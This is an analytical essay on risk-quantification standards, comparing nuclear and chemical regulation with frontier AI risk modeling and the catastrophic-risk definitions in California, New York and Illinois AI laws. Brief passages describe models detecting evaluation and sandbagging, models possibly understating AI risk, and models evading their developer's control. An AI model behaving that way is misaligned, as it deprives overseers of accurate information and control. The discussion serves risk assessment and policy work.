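For a time, federal guidelines went much further than the "remote and speculative" standard. The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, told agencies that lacked important information about possible harm to describe the worst case and say how likely it was. The NRC declined to adopt this requirement, and Becker held that it did not have to.

In 1986 the Council replaced the worst-case rule with one that required agencies to consider unlikely catastrophic effects, as long as credible science supported the analysis and it was not pure conjecture. This was a sensible compromise, because it excluded stories like the stranger's promise without setting a numerical cutoff. The Council withdrew its NEPA regulations in 2025. The statute still requires agencies to study "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but without the Council's rule, agencies and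 courts have to decide for themselves when an unlikely disaster is foreseeable.

*State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012) concerned used reactor fuel, which remains dangerous for an extremely long time. The NRC had "reasonable assurance" that a permanent underground storage site would be available when necessary, so it did not examine what would happen if nobody ever built one. Chief Judge Sentelle, writing for the D.C. Circuit, found this inadequate. He wrote that an agency must look at both the probability of a harmful event and its consequences. It may find no significant impact if the probability is remote and speculative, or if the combination of probability and harm is small enough.

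The first of these grounds is a cutoff of the kind Adler criticizes, and the second is close to his expected-value approach. "Reasonable assurance" did not satisfy the first ground, because a site might well never open. The NRC redid its analysis, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the new version in 2016.

In 2024, the NRC relied on the second ground when it revised its general environmental study for renewing reactor licenses. It multiplied the consequences of severe accidents by their probability and called the result "small". Its new estimates were on average about 120 times lower than the cautious upper limits it had used in 1996. Environmental groups objected that the agency had neglected aging equipment and climate change. In *Beyond Nuclear, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, the D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge, partly because the estimated risk would have to rise more than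 a hundredfold before it cast doubt on the finding.

A wide margin like this lets the agency rely on a probability estimate without claiming that it is exact. But the margin helps only if it is larger than the likely error. The NRC could draw on decades of operating experience and more than 80 renewed licenses. With a new technology, an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of more than 100.

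Before a court considers any of this, the people suing must show that the risk injures them. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit calculated that members of an environmental group would wait about 12,000 years for the first death from a pesticide rule, and it refused to hear the case. It later withdrew that opinion, admitted errors in its assumptions and found the risk sufficient. Leiter (2009), in *Substance or Illusion?*, criticizes the court for continuing to require a "substantial" risk. She argues that small risks can be real injuries and that legislators are better placed than judges to decide which ones people may sue over. In *Beyond Nuclear* the judges accepted that people living near reactors could sue. A danger that everyone shares equally could be harder to bring to court, because judges usually want an injury particular to the person suing.

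### The NRC's safety goals

In 1983 the NRC also set a goal of keeping the chance of a large-scale core melt below 1 in 10,000 for each year a reactor operates. It refused to make the number a binding limit because the methods for estimating such probabilities were too uncertain to show whether a plant met it. It relied instead on several layers of protection, including safety equipment, sites away from large populations and emergency plans. This approach lets a regulator impose firm requirements without first proving that a plant exceeds a numerical risk limit.

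It also matters whether risk is counted per reactor or for the whole country. At the end of 2024 the United States had 94 operating commercial reactors. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a core melt every year, the country should expect about one core melt a century. A regulator who wanted to keep the national risk constant would have to make each reactor safer as the number of reactors grew.

The 1986 goal for people living near a plant has a different gap, because it concerns the risk to an average individual regardless of how many people live nearby. In the Limerick case, Becker pointed out that the same accident poses a greater total risk near a large city. Planners expected about seven million people to live within 50 miles of Limerick by 2000, yet the goal would allow the same individual risk there as at a remote plant.

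## Can frontier AI risk be measured the way chemical risk is?

Nobody can yet measure the risk from frontier AI the way agencies measure the risk from a chemical. A chemical risk assessment depends on an estimate of how much harm follows from a given dose. Evaluators can test what an AI model can do, but they have no record of how much harm follows from a given level of ability. Some researchers instead use methods from nuclear engineering, which estimate the probability of a disaster from the chain of events that would lead to it. The estimates these methods produce for AI are still too uncertain for a regulator to rely on alone.

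### The Red Book's four steps

In 1983 the National Research Council published a report on how federal agencies assess risk. The four steps in the "Red Book", as the report is known, became the standard way to describe risk assessment.

Scientists begin with hazard identification, in which they decide whether a substance can cause a particular harm. In dose-response assessment, they estimate how the probability of that harm changes with the dose. In exposure assessment, they work out how many people take in the substance, how much they take in, and for how long. Finally, in risk characterization, they combine these results into an estimate of the risk and explain how uncertain it is.

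The Red Book also distinguished assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. Justice Stevens had made a similar distinction in the Benzene case.

### From a slope to a lifetime risk

Suppose scientists study workers who breathed a solvent at 100 ppm for 45 years, and find that it gave 10% of them a fatal cancer. Nobody has data on lower exposures, so the scientists use a linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every exposure carries some risk and that the risk is proportional to the dose. The model's slope is 10% divided by 100 ppm, or 1 in 1,000 per ppm.

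Measurements then show that 50,000 workers breathe the solvent today at an average of 2 ppm. Multiplying 2 ppm by the slope gives each of them a risk of 2 in 1,000 over a working life, twice the level OSHA treats as clearly significant. Across all 50,000 workers, the expected number of deaths is 100.

But other curves fit the evidence at 100 ppm equally well. The risk might rise with the square of the dose, or the body might repair all the damage below some threshold:

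| Assumed curve | Risk at 100 ppm | Risk at 2 ppm | Expected deaths among 50,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10% | 1 in 500 | 100 |
| Square of the dose | 10% | 1 in 25,000 | 2 |
| No effect below 5 ppm | 10% | None | 0 |

The choice of curve could decide whether OSHA regulates the solvent. A small study at an intermediate dose would not help much. Among 50 workers at 50 ppm, the straight line predicts 2.5 extra deaths and the squared curve predicts 1.25, a difference that chance could easily hide. The ratio between the two predictions also grows as exposure falls, from 2 at 50 ppm to 50 at 2 ppm and 100,000 at 0.001 ppm.

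Agencies often choose the straight line because it is fairly cautious and has some support in biology. A chemical risk estimate is therefore partly a policy choice, and critics should not hold AI risk estimates to a standard that toxicology doesn't meet either. Still, the scientists in this example can draw their line from what happened to real people at 100 ppm, and there is no comparable data point for an AI catastrophe.

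### What would count as a dose of AI?

Hazard identification carries over to AI fairly well. Evaluators can give a model tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and see whether it succeeds. Knowing which tasks to try is harder, because a general-purpose model can do many things its developer never planned.

The next step requires something to put on the horizontal axis of the curve. There are three obvious candidates:

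| Candidate | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can forecast it before training | More efficient methods can produce the same ability with less compute |
| Measured capability | It is closer to what would cause the harm | Tests cover narrow skills and often understate what a determined user could achieve |
| Scale of access | Developers can count their users and restrict access | One skilled attacker may matter more than a million ordinary users |

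In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend compute only as a first filter to pick out models that need closer study, and consider capability a better guide to risk. Scale of access measures exposure, since it affects how many people could misuse the model or suffer if it fails. Exposure to AI differs from exposure to a solvent in that people can be at risk without using the model. For example, they can lose power when an attacker uses a chatbot to disable the electric grid.

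Measured capability is therefore the best candidate for dose, but four problems would remain even if the tests were very good.

A toxicologist can assume that people's bodies will respond to benzene next year much as they do now. The harm from a capable AI model depends on what attackers try and how well defenders prepare, and each group adjusts to the other. A model that can find a software flaw is dangerous while the flaw is widespread and much less so once companies have fixed it. The same test score can therefore correspond to different risks in different years.

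AI models also change. Benzene is the same molecule in every study, but developers keep updating their models and users connect them to new tools, so an assessment can be out of date before anyone has finished reviewing it.

The third problem is the lack of a record. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and point out that nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against past events the way insurers check a flood model against past floods. The absence of an event does give a rough upper limit on its probability. If a type of attack has not happened in 20 years, its yearly probability in that period was probably below about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is far too high to be reassuring, and it describes years when attackers mostly lacked help from capable AI.

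Finally, a model may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. Participants in the workshop worried about "evaluation awareness", in which a model detects that it is being tested. Such a model might deliberately perform worse, which researchers call sandbagging, so a low score could mean that the model is weak or that it concealed its abilities. Toxicologists don't have this problem with rats, although they do have trouble extrapolating from rats to people.

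### Event trees and reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers faced a similar lack of data when they began estimating the chance of a severe reactor accident. Too few had happened to estimate the rate by counting them, but engineers could collect data on how often pumps, valves and generators failed. Probabilistic risk assessment combines the probabilities of these smaller failures to estimate the probability of a severe accident.

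An event tree begins with something going wrong and branches at each safety system, depending on whether that system works. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10 chance of losing outside power in a given year. Its backup generator fails 1 time in 100 when needed, and its emergency cooling system also fails 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent, the chance that all three happen in a year is 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000.

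A fault tree instead starts with the disaster, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backward to every combination of failures that could cause it. If two failures must happen together, the engineer multiplies their probabilities, provided they are independent. If either one would be enough, she adds the probabilities, which is a good approximation when both are small.

Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper describes the federal Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Such estimates can go badly wrong when one event can cause several failures. In the example above, a flood that stops the generator might also damage the emergency cooling system. If the cooling system fails in half the cases where the generator fails, the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 2,000, or 50 times the earlier figure, even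 though each component is as reliable as before.

The method is useful even when the final number is doubtful, because engineers can follow the branches to see which failure contributes most to the risk and add protection there. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) aims to bring this advantage to AI but identifies some obstacles. AI systems adapt to new contexts, it is hard to see how they reach their outputs, and assessors must consider effects on society as well as technical failures.

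The method starts with a systematic list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths from these features to possible harms, and also work backward from the harms. The probability of a harmful scenario is the chance that the capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it if it does, times the chance that the misuse causes harm. Assessors use broad probability bands instead of precise figures and write down their assumptions. The result is a report card of risk levels. Broad bands suit the quality of the evidence, but they could hide an improvement in safety that leaves the risk in the same band.

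### From a tolerable risk to a capability limit

Most frontier AI companies make decisions using capability thresholds. If tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability, the company is supposed to add stated safeguards. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues contrasted these with risk thresholds, which directly limit how likely a given level of harm may be. Regulators in other industries already use risk thresholds. British nuclear regulators, for instance, treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

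Koessler and colleagues proposed using a risk threshold to set the capability threshold. For example, suppose a regulator will tolerate at most 0.001 additional successful biological attacks a year on average, and experts expect two serious attempts a year. A model's help may then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.05 percentage points. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which evaluators find that the model's help would exceed this limit. If safeguards reliably block nine out of ten attackers, the limit for each remaining attacker rises to 0.5 percentage points, so the developer could release a more capable model.

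This shows the reasoning behind a capability threshold, including its weak points. If there are really 20 attempts a year, the limit for each one falls to a tenth of what the regulator calculated.

Koessler and colleagues thought AI risk estimates were too unreliable in 2024 to decide whether a company may release a model. They wanted companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They still saw reasons to set a risk threshold: it makes it harder for a company to decide what risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate, helps direct safety spending to the largest dangers, and avoids committing companies to particular safeguards too early. But a firm threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and someone has to decide how to weigh the harms against the benefits. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators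 had the best claim to make that decision.

### An attempt to estimate cyber risk

The most detailed attempt to quantify AI risk concerns cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

The expected yearly damage from each kind of attack can be estimated by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Suppose 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each factor by half, the damage rises about fivefold, to $101 million. Errors also multiply, so if each of the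 original estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from $1.25 million to $320 million instead of $20 million.

Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage from attacks that make little or no use of AI, drawing on past attacks, reports on current threats and expert review. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. They then estimated how the four factors would change for models with different scores on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. The result is close to a dose-response curve, with the test score as the dose and yearly damage as the response. But the shape of the curve depends on experts' judgments, since nobody has observed how damage changes with a model's score.

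For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Finding enough experts for every scenario would have been difficult, so the researchers also asked language models to act as experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers then used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks values from the experts' ranges and combines them to produce a spread of possible totals.

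*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet et al., 2025) describes expert judgment and Monte Carlo simulation as two ways to deal with scarce data. But the simulation adds no evidence. It shows how uncertain the total risk is if the experts' ranges are right. If those ranges are all too optimistic, the result will be too optimistic as well.

In the models, the most capable AI available during the research increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage was significantly higher again with a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in both tests. No single factor explained the increase across all the scenarios, and neither amateurs nor skilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers at this stage.

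The experts' disagreements are a good reason to follow that advice. The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their estimates spread further apart as the test tasks became harder. The curve is therefore least certain for the most capable models, which worry regulators most. The language models gave lower estimates of total risk than the humans and were more confident in them, especially at high capability levels. A regulator who used them to save money might therefore underestimate the danger. Relying on AI systems to estimate AI risk would also be odd, particularly if a future model could have some reason to understate it.

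### Bayesian networks

Multiplying four factors is simple but can miss how they affect each other. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows, with tables of probabilities that show how each variable depends on the ones pointing to it. When new evidence about one variable arrives, a computer updates the probabilities of the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) proposes using such networks to estimate how close AI is to an intolerable level of cyber risk.

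They illustrate the idea with phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message to get someone to reveal information or click a link. They cite an experiment in which a largely automated AI system persuaded 54% of recipients to click, about the same as human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. These two click rates are enough to build a very small network. If 20% of attackers' messages are as effective as the AI system's and the rest are ordinary, the overall click rate is 20% of 54 plus 80% of 12, or about 20%. If new evidence raises the estimated share of the more effective messages to 60%, the predicted click rate rises to 37%. An analyst can also reason backward from a click to the kind of message that caused it. With a 20% share, about 53% of the people who clicked would have received one of the more effective messages.

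A useful network would need many more variables, including how easily attackers can obtain a model, how many messages they send and how well filters work. Jackson and colleagues would draw the inputs from capability tests, reports of real attacks, studies of human behavior and expert opinion. The output could be the probability that a risk is "Low", "Medium", "High" or "Intolerable". People would still have to decide what "intolerable" means, which Jackson and colleagues describe as a social question rather than a statistical one.

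The networks have practical problems too. A variable with five causes, each either present or absent, needs probabilities for 32 combinations, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. A standard network can't contain loops, so it has trouble representing attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Some of the data may be biased, because security companies can profit by exaggerating a threat.

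Even a count of attacks can be hard to interpret. Jackson and colleagues report that an industry group recorded about 1.1 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as five years earlier. The count does not show how many of the additional attacks involved AI, or how many would have happened without it.

### Which problems more research could solve

The experts at the workshop favored building several risk models with different assumptions instead of one large one. If the models produce similar results, people have more reason to trust them, and if the results differ, researchers can look for the assumption responsible. Jackson and colleagues add in their workshop paper that two models may produce very different damage estimates and still rank the same safeguards in the same order. That shared ranking would be enough to choose between safeguards, but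 not to show that a risk exceeds a legal limit.

The workshop paper also warns that most AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Ignoring this link could understate the risk, as happened with the flood at the nuclear plant, where ignoring a common cause made the disaster look far less likely than it was.

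Setting a limit on total risk is also difficult because researchers can model only some of the ways AI could cause harm. The sum of their scenarios may be well below the true total. Chemical agencies, by contrast, usually try to overestimate risk. A regulator who compared a partial AI estimate with a limit designed for chemical risks could easily approve a dangerous model.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and sorts the unsolved problems by cause. Some exist because scientists disagree, and others because AI companies' methods conflict with established risk management. In a third group, people broadly agree on what to do but have not done it. For example, most organizations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, although several methods for doing so exist.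 A regulator could require companies to make such a list now, but requiring a reliable risk estimate would not produce one if scientists don't know how to make it.

Companies can also use a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. This does not require a single number for the total risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize recent AI safety cases for concentrating on whether a finished model passes its tests. They argue that aircraft engines are safe mainly because engineers reduced the danger throughout the design, and that testing is only one part of the argument. This is good advice, especially if a model may conceal its abilities in a test. But companies still have to define "acceptably safe", which means deciding how much risk is too much.

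### What companies say they will tolerate

Companies have mostly avoided that decision in public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

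Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Meta did best with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Some companies did describe what they meant by a severe outcome. OpenAI's policy referred to the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and xAI's to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks. But no company combined severity with probability. A reader of OpenAI's policy could not tell whether the company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of such a disaster or only a 1 in a million chance.

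The scores are based on written commitments, and a company could be more or less careful in practice than its policy suggests. Stelling and colleagues also describe their criteria as an aspiration, not a standard that companies could already be expected to meet. The study comes from SaferAI, which also developed the cyber risk models described above, so it is not surprising that the criteria favor explicit estimates. Some policies have changed since the study, including Anthropic's, which was replaced in February 2026. The finding that no policy states a probability is more reliable than the scores, because anyone can check it by reading the policies.

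### Are rough numbers better than none?

Critics of quantification share Justice Marshall's worry that numbers will make guesses look like science. Participants in the 2026 workshop had similar doubts about very detailed AI risk models, which can give a "false sense of accuracy" when small changes in poorly supported assumptions alter the result.

The reply is that vague words are worse because nobody can tell when they are wrong. Company policies often refer to "meaningful" or "significant" help to an attacker. If a company says that its model doesn't provide meaningful help, an outsider can't test the claim without knowing how much help counts. By contrast, Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses hardly change, researchers can see that something went wrong and revise the model. Experts who disagree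 about a number can also find out which step of the calculation they disagree about.

This reply is strong for ordinary cybercrime, where many attacks each year can be compared with the prediction, but much weaker for an engineered epidemic. Researchers could check parts of an epidemic estimate, for instance by measuring how much a model helps people with a harmless laboratory task, and they could test how much the total changes when they vary each assumption. But if they estimate the yearly probability of such an epidemic at 1 in 10,000, even several decades without one would not show whether they were right. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can require that a catastrophic failure happen less than once in a billion flight hours because engineers can test the parts and learn from a great deal of flying.

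A threshold can also be specific without including a probability. Meta's policy refers to vulnerabilities that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, on average, and another company, Magic, refers to a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. Outsiders with access to the model could test whether it had reached either threshold, but the test would not measure how much danger the model added.

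For now, the most defensible approach is for a regulator to estimate the risk as a wide range, publish the assumptions behind it, and use it to choose specific capability thresholds that outsiders can test. The regulator should also explain which harms the estimate leaves out. If experts cannot agree even on a range, the regulator could rely on their judgment without a number, as Justice Powell would have allowed in the Benzene case if the available methods had failed.

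## How do US frontier AI laws define catastrophic risk?

Three states have enacted laws on frontier AI. All three define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. None specifies how likely the harm must be. California enacted the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed a revised version of that state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, as MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July.

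### The definition, clause by clause

The definition of catastrophic risk is nearly identical in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law; the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| Element | What all three laws require |
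|---|---|
| Probability | A "foreseeable and material risk", with no figure |
| Causation | The developer's work on the model, or its use or release, "will materially contribute" to the harm |
| Casualties | Death of or serious injury to more than 50 people |
| Property | Or more than $1 billion in damage or loss |
| Number of events | A single incident |
| Type of conduct | The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user |
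| Exclusions | Information available in much the same form from a public source other than a foundation model; lawful federal activity; harm involving other software to which the model did not materially contribute |
| Models covered | Foundation models (general-purpose models trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliates |

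A risk has to meet the tests for both harm and conduct to be catastrophic. Under the statute, a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon poses a catastrophic risk only if the weapon could cause harm on the required scale. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* instead lists the three types of conduct as if any one were enough.

The words "materially contribute" mean that the model does not have to be the only cause. A developer cannot escape the definition by arguing that someone who makes a biological weapon also needs a laboratory and materials. The Clean Air Act similarly covers vehicles that "cause, or contribute to" dangerous pollution, but "materially" in the AI laws probably excludes negligible contributions.

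The exclusion for public information concerns how much danger a model adds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised legislators to focus on this "marginal risk", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). If a textbook already contains the same information in much the same form, the model's answer does not count toward catastrophic risk. A developer cannot use the exclusion just because a competitor's model gives the same answer. Without that limit, developers could cite each other's models, and the exclusion would cover more information as models improved.

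California and New York also leave out losses in equity value. If a cyberattack destroys $200 million of a company's data and its shares then lose $2 billion in value, only the $200 million counts.

### Where 50 people and $1 billion came from

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the committee's analysis, the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" or was capable of enabling critical harm. The Toxic Substances Control Act also uses "unreasonable risk" as its test.

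Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted any rules to be based on "empirical evidence and science". He then commissioned the working group's report. Senator Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, introduced SB 53 as a much narrower bill based on disclosure.

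An earlier draft of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, according to another analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By September 2025 the threshold had dropped to 50, while the $1 billion figure was unchanged. The lower threshold widened the bill's scope, although most of the changes that the committee lists in its September analysis narrowed it.

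The committee explained the types of conduct by writing that each would have required expert-level knowledge before frontier models existed. It gave no reason for the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, and the legislature did not explain them in its findings at the start of the law either. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill with a similar name, instead uses 100 or more people or at least $1 billion.

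New York took its figures from California. In the first version of the RAISE Act, harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the act or replace its entire text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how she and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a version that took much of the California text and kept some of New York's provisions. Matching laws are easier for companies to follow, but three states' use of the same numbers is not evidence that anyone worked them out carefully.

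An arbitrary threshold can still be useful, just as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour is enforceable even though 54 would have done as well. But the AI laws' thresholds for property damage and casualties do not fit together very well. At $6 million per life, the value in Adler's example of a polluting process, $1 billion in property damage is equivalent to about 167 deaths. The property threshold is therefore more than three times as high as the casualty threshold, and the gap is wider if most of the casualties are injuries.

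### A minimum harm instead of a minimum probability

Under the OSH Act, "material impairment" of a single worker's health is enough harm, but the Benzene decision requires a significant risk of that impairment. The AI laws instead require harm to more than 50 people at once and give no figure for its probability.

If an AI system caused one accident a year that killed 51 Americans, each accident would be large enough to count as catastrophic, but together they would add only about 1.5 in 10 million to each person's yearly risk of death, averaged over 340 million people. OSHA's benchmark of 1 in 1,000 over a working life is about 1 in 45,000 a year, roughly 150 times as high.

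The table compares this case with three others. The first assumes 100,000 exposed workers, and the rest spread the risk over the whole US population.

| Hazard | Risk of death per person over 45 years | Expected deaths over 45 years | More than 50 casualties in one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solvent that meets OSHA's benchmark | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | No |
| An accident that kills 51 people every year | About 1 in 150,000 | About 2,300 | Yes |
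| A fault that kills 40 people every year | About 1 in 190,000 | 1,800 | No |
| A one-in-a-million yearly chance of 10 million deaths | About 1 in 760,000 | 450 | Yes |

The fault that kills 40 people a year has four times as many expected deaths as the very unlikely disaster, but only the disaster is severe enough to meet the definition. Of the four, only the solvent reaches OSHA's benchmark, and it has the fewest expected deaths.

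These figures depend on who is exposed. If the accident killed 51 people every year in one town of 50,000, each resident's risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year, far above OSHA's benchmark. But AI disasters could strike almost anyone, so they would usually look small under a test of individual risk.

There are good reasons to base an AI law on severity. A developer can judge whether an engineered epidemic would kill more than 50 people much more easily than it can estimate the chance of one. If the states had required a 1 in 1,000 risk, developers could have answered that nobody had shown a risk that high, and the laws might have applied to nothing. A disaster that harms many people at once can also overwhelm hospitals and emergency services, while the same harm spread across separate accidents would not.

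The definition treats all risks above its threshold alike. An incident that seriously injures 51 people and one that kills most of humanity both qualify, and the definition does not call for greater effort to prevent the second. A company may set several tiers of danger in its own safety policy, but the laws do not require it to.

### How likely is "material"?

None of the three laws defines "foreseeable" or "material". "Material" might mean the harm must be reasonably likely. It might also mean the probability and severity together must be large enough to matter, which is how Judge Wright read "endanger" in the leaded gasoline case. A very small chance of ten million deaths could be material under the second reading but not the first.

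Two companies could therefore set very different thresholds in good faith. One might ignore any disaster with a yearly chance below 1 in 100, while another might ignore only those below 1 in 100,000. Both could claim to follow the law, though the first would be ignoring disasters up to a thousand times as likely.

Drafters have tried other words. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly uses "foreseeable and non-trivial risk", which resembles the de minimis doctrine because it would exclude only the smallest risks. "Material" seems to require a somewhat greater risk. "Probable consequence", from New York's first version, sounds stricter still, although it may have been mainly a test of causation.

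The uncertainty could matter in a dispute. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), the California committee's May 2025 background paper for a hearing, called the risks of frontier models "for the moment, speculative and remote", but warned that the consequences might be catastrophic or even existential. Courts use almost the same words for risks that an agency may leave out of an environmental review. A developer could have cited the paper to argue that its models posed no material risk.

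SB 53 protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, told the committee that this wording was too subjective for anyone to know when a report was justified. They had a point, but the same vagueness gives their members a good deal of freedom in deciding which dangers to assess.

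### What the laws require

The main duties apply to a developer once it uses enough computing power and, for the heavier duties, earns enough revenue. They do not depend on a finding that any model is dangerous. The definition of catastrophic risk mostly determines which dangers the developer has to write about.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document that describes how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must explain which capability thresholds the developer uses, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside testers and how it protects its model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. Normally every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use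 of its models.

Frontier developers with less revenue have much lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report serious incidents, but they do not have to publish a risk assessment.

The states differ in several other ways:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
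| Independent audit of large developers | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration of large developers | None | Disclosure statement and fee from 2027 | Disclosure statement and fee from 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three laws require a developer to tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is the source for the Illinois penalties.

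The audit is the largest difference, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and must receive unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties but does not have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a company could pass with a weak framework that it follows carefully. California and New York also considered audits, but California's legislators removed them from SB 53 before passing it, and New York's final RAISE Act omits them, according to MultiState.

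### Does any provision stop a release?

None of these provisions bars a developer from releasing a model because it is too dangerous. New York and Illinois do have a registration requirement, which forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid the fee. In New York, the statement must identify the company and its offices, major owners and contacts, and a company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

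In all three laws, the closest thing to a binding restriction is the requirement that a large developer comply with the framework it writes. If the framework says that the company will not release a model above a certain capability threshold, releasing one violates the law. But the company can change the framework without state approval, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

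The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. For a first offense, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million. The first version of the RAISE Act allowed penalties of $10 million, and $30 million for repeat offenses. A developer that expected to earn billions from a model might reasonably fear bad publicity more than the fines in the enacted laws.

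### Harms that fall outside

The list of conduct leaves out some disasters as deadly as those it includes. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal group directs a model step by step in an attack on hospital computers and 60 patients die, the definition does not seem to cover the attack unless the model also evaded someone's control. This gap is serious because much of the concern about AI and cyberattacks is about people using models as tools.

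Ordinary malfunctions may also fall outside the definitions. If hospitals relied on a model that recommended the wrong dose of a drug and 60 patients died, nobody would have made a weapon or committed a listed crime, and the model would not have evaded control. Existing law on medical products or negligence might apply, but the developer would not have to cover the danger in its framework.

The single-incident rule also excludes harm that accumulates across incidents. If AI systems carried out 10,000 separate thefts of $500,000 each, the losses would total $5 billion, but no single theft would come close to the threshold. The laws do not define "incident", so whether harm qualifies could depend on how someone counts incidents. If a model exploited the same software flaw at 1,000 companies over one weekend, that might count as one incident or 1,000. Probability cutoffs have the same weakness.

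The definition also excludes broader social harms, such as job losses and the concentration of economic power in a few companies, although the committee discussed them at length. This omission is easier to defend, because a law about sudden disasters does not have to solve every problem with AI, and a safety framework would be a poor tool for dealing with unemployment.

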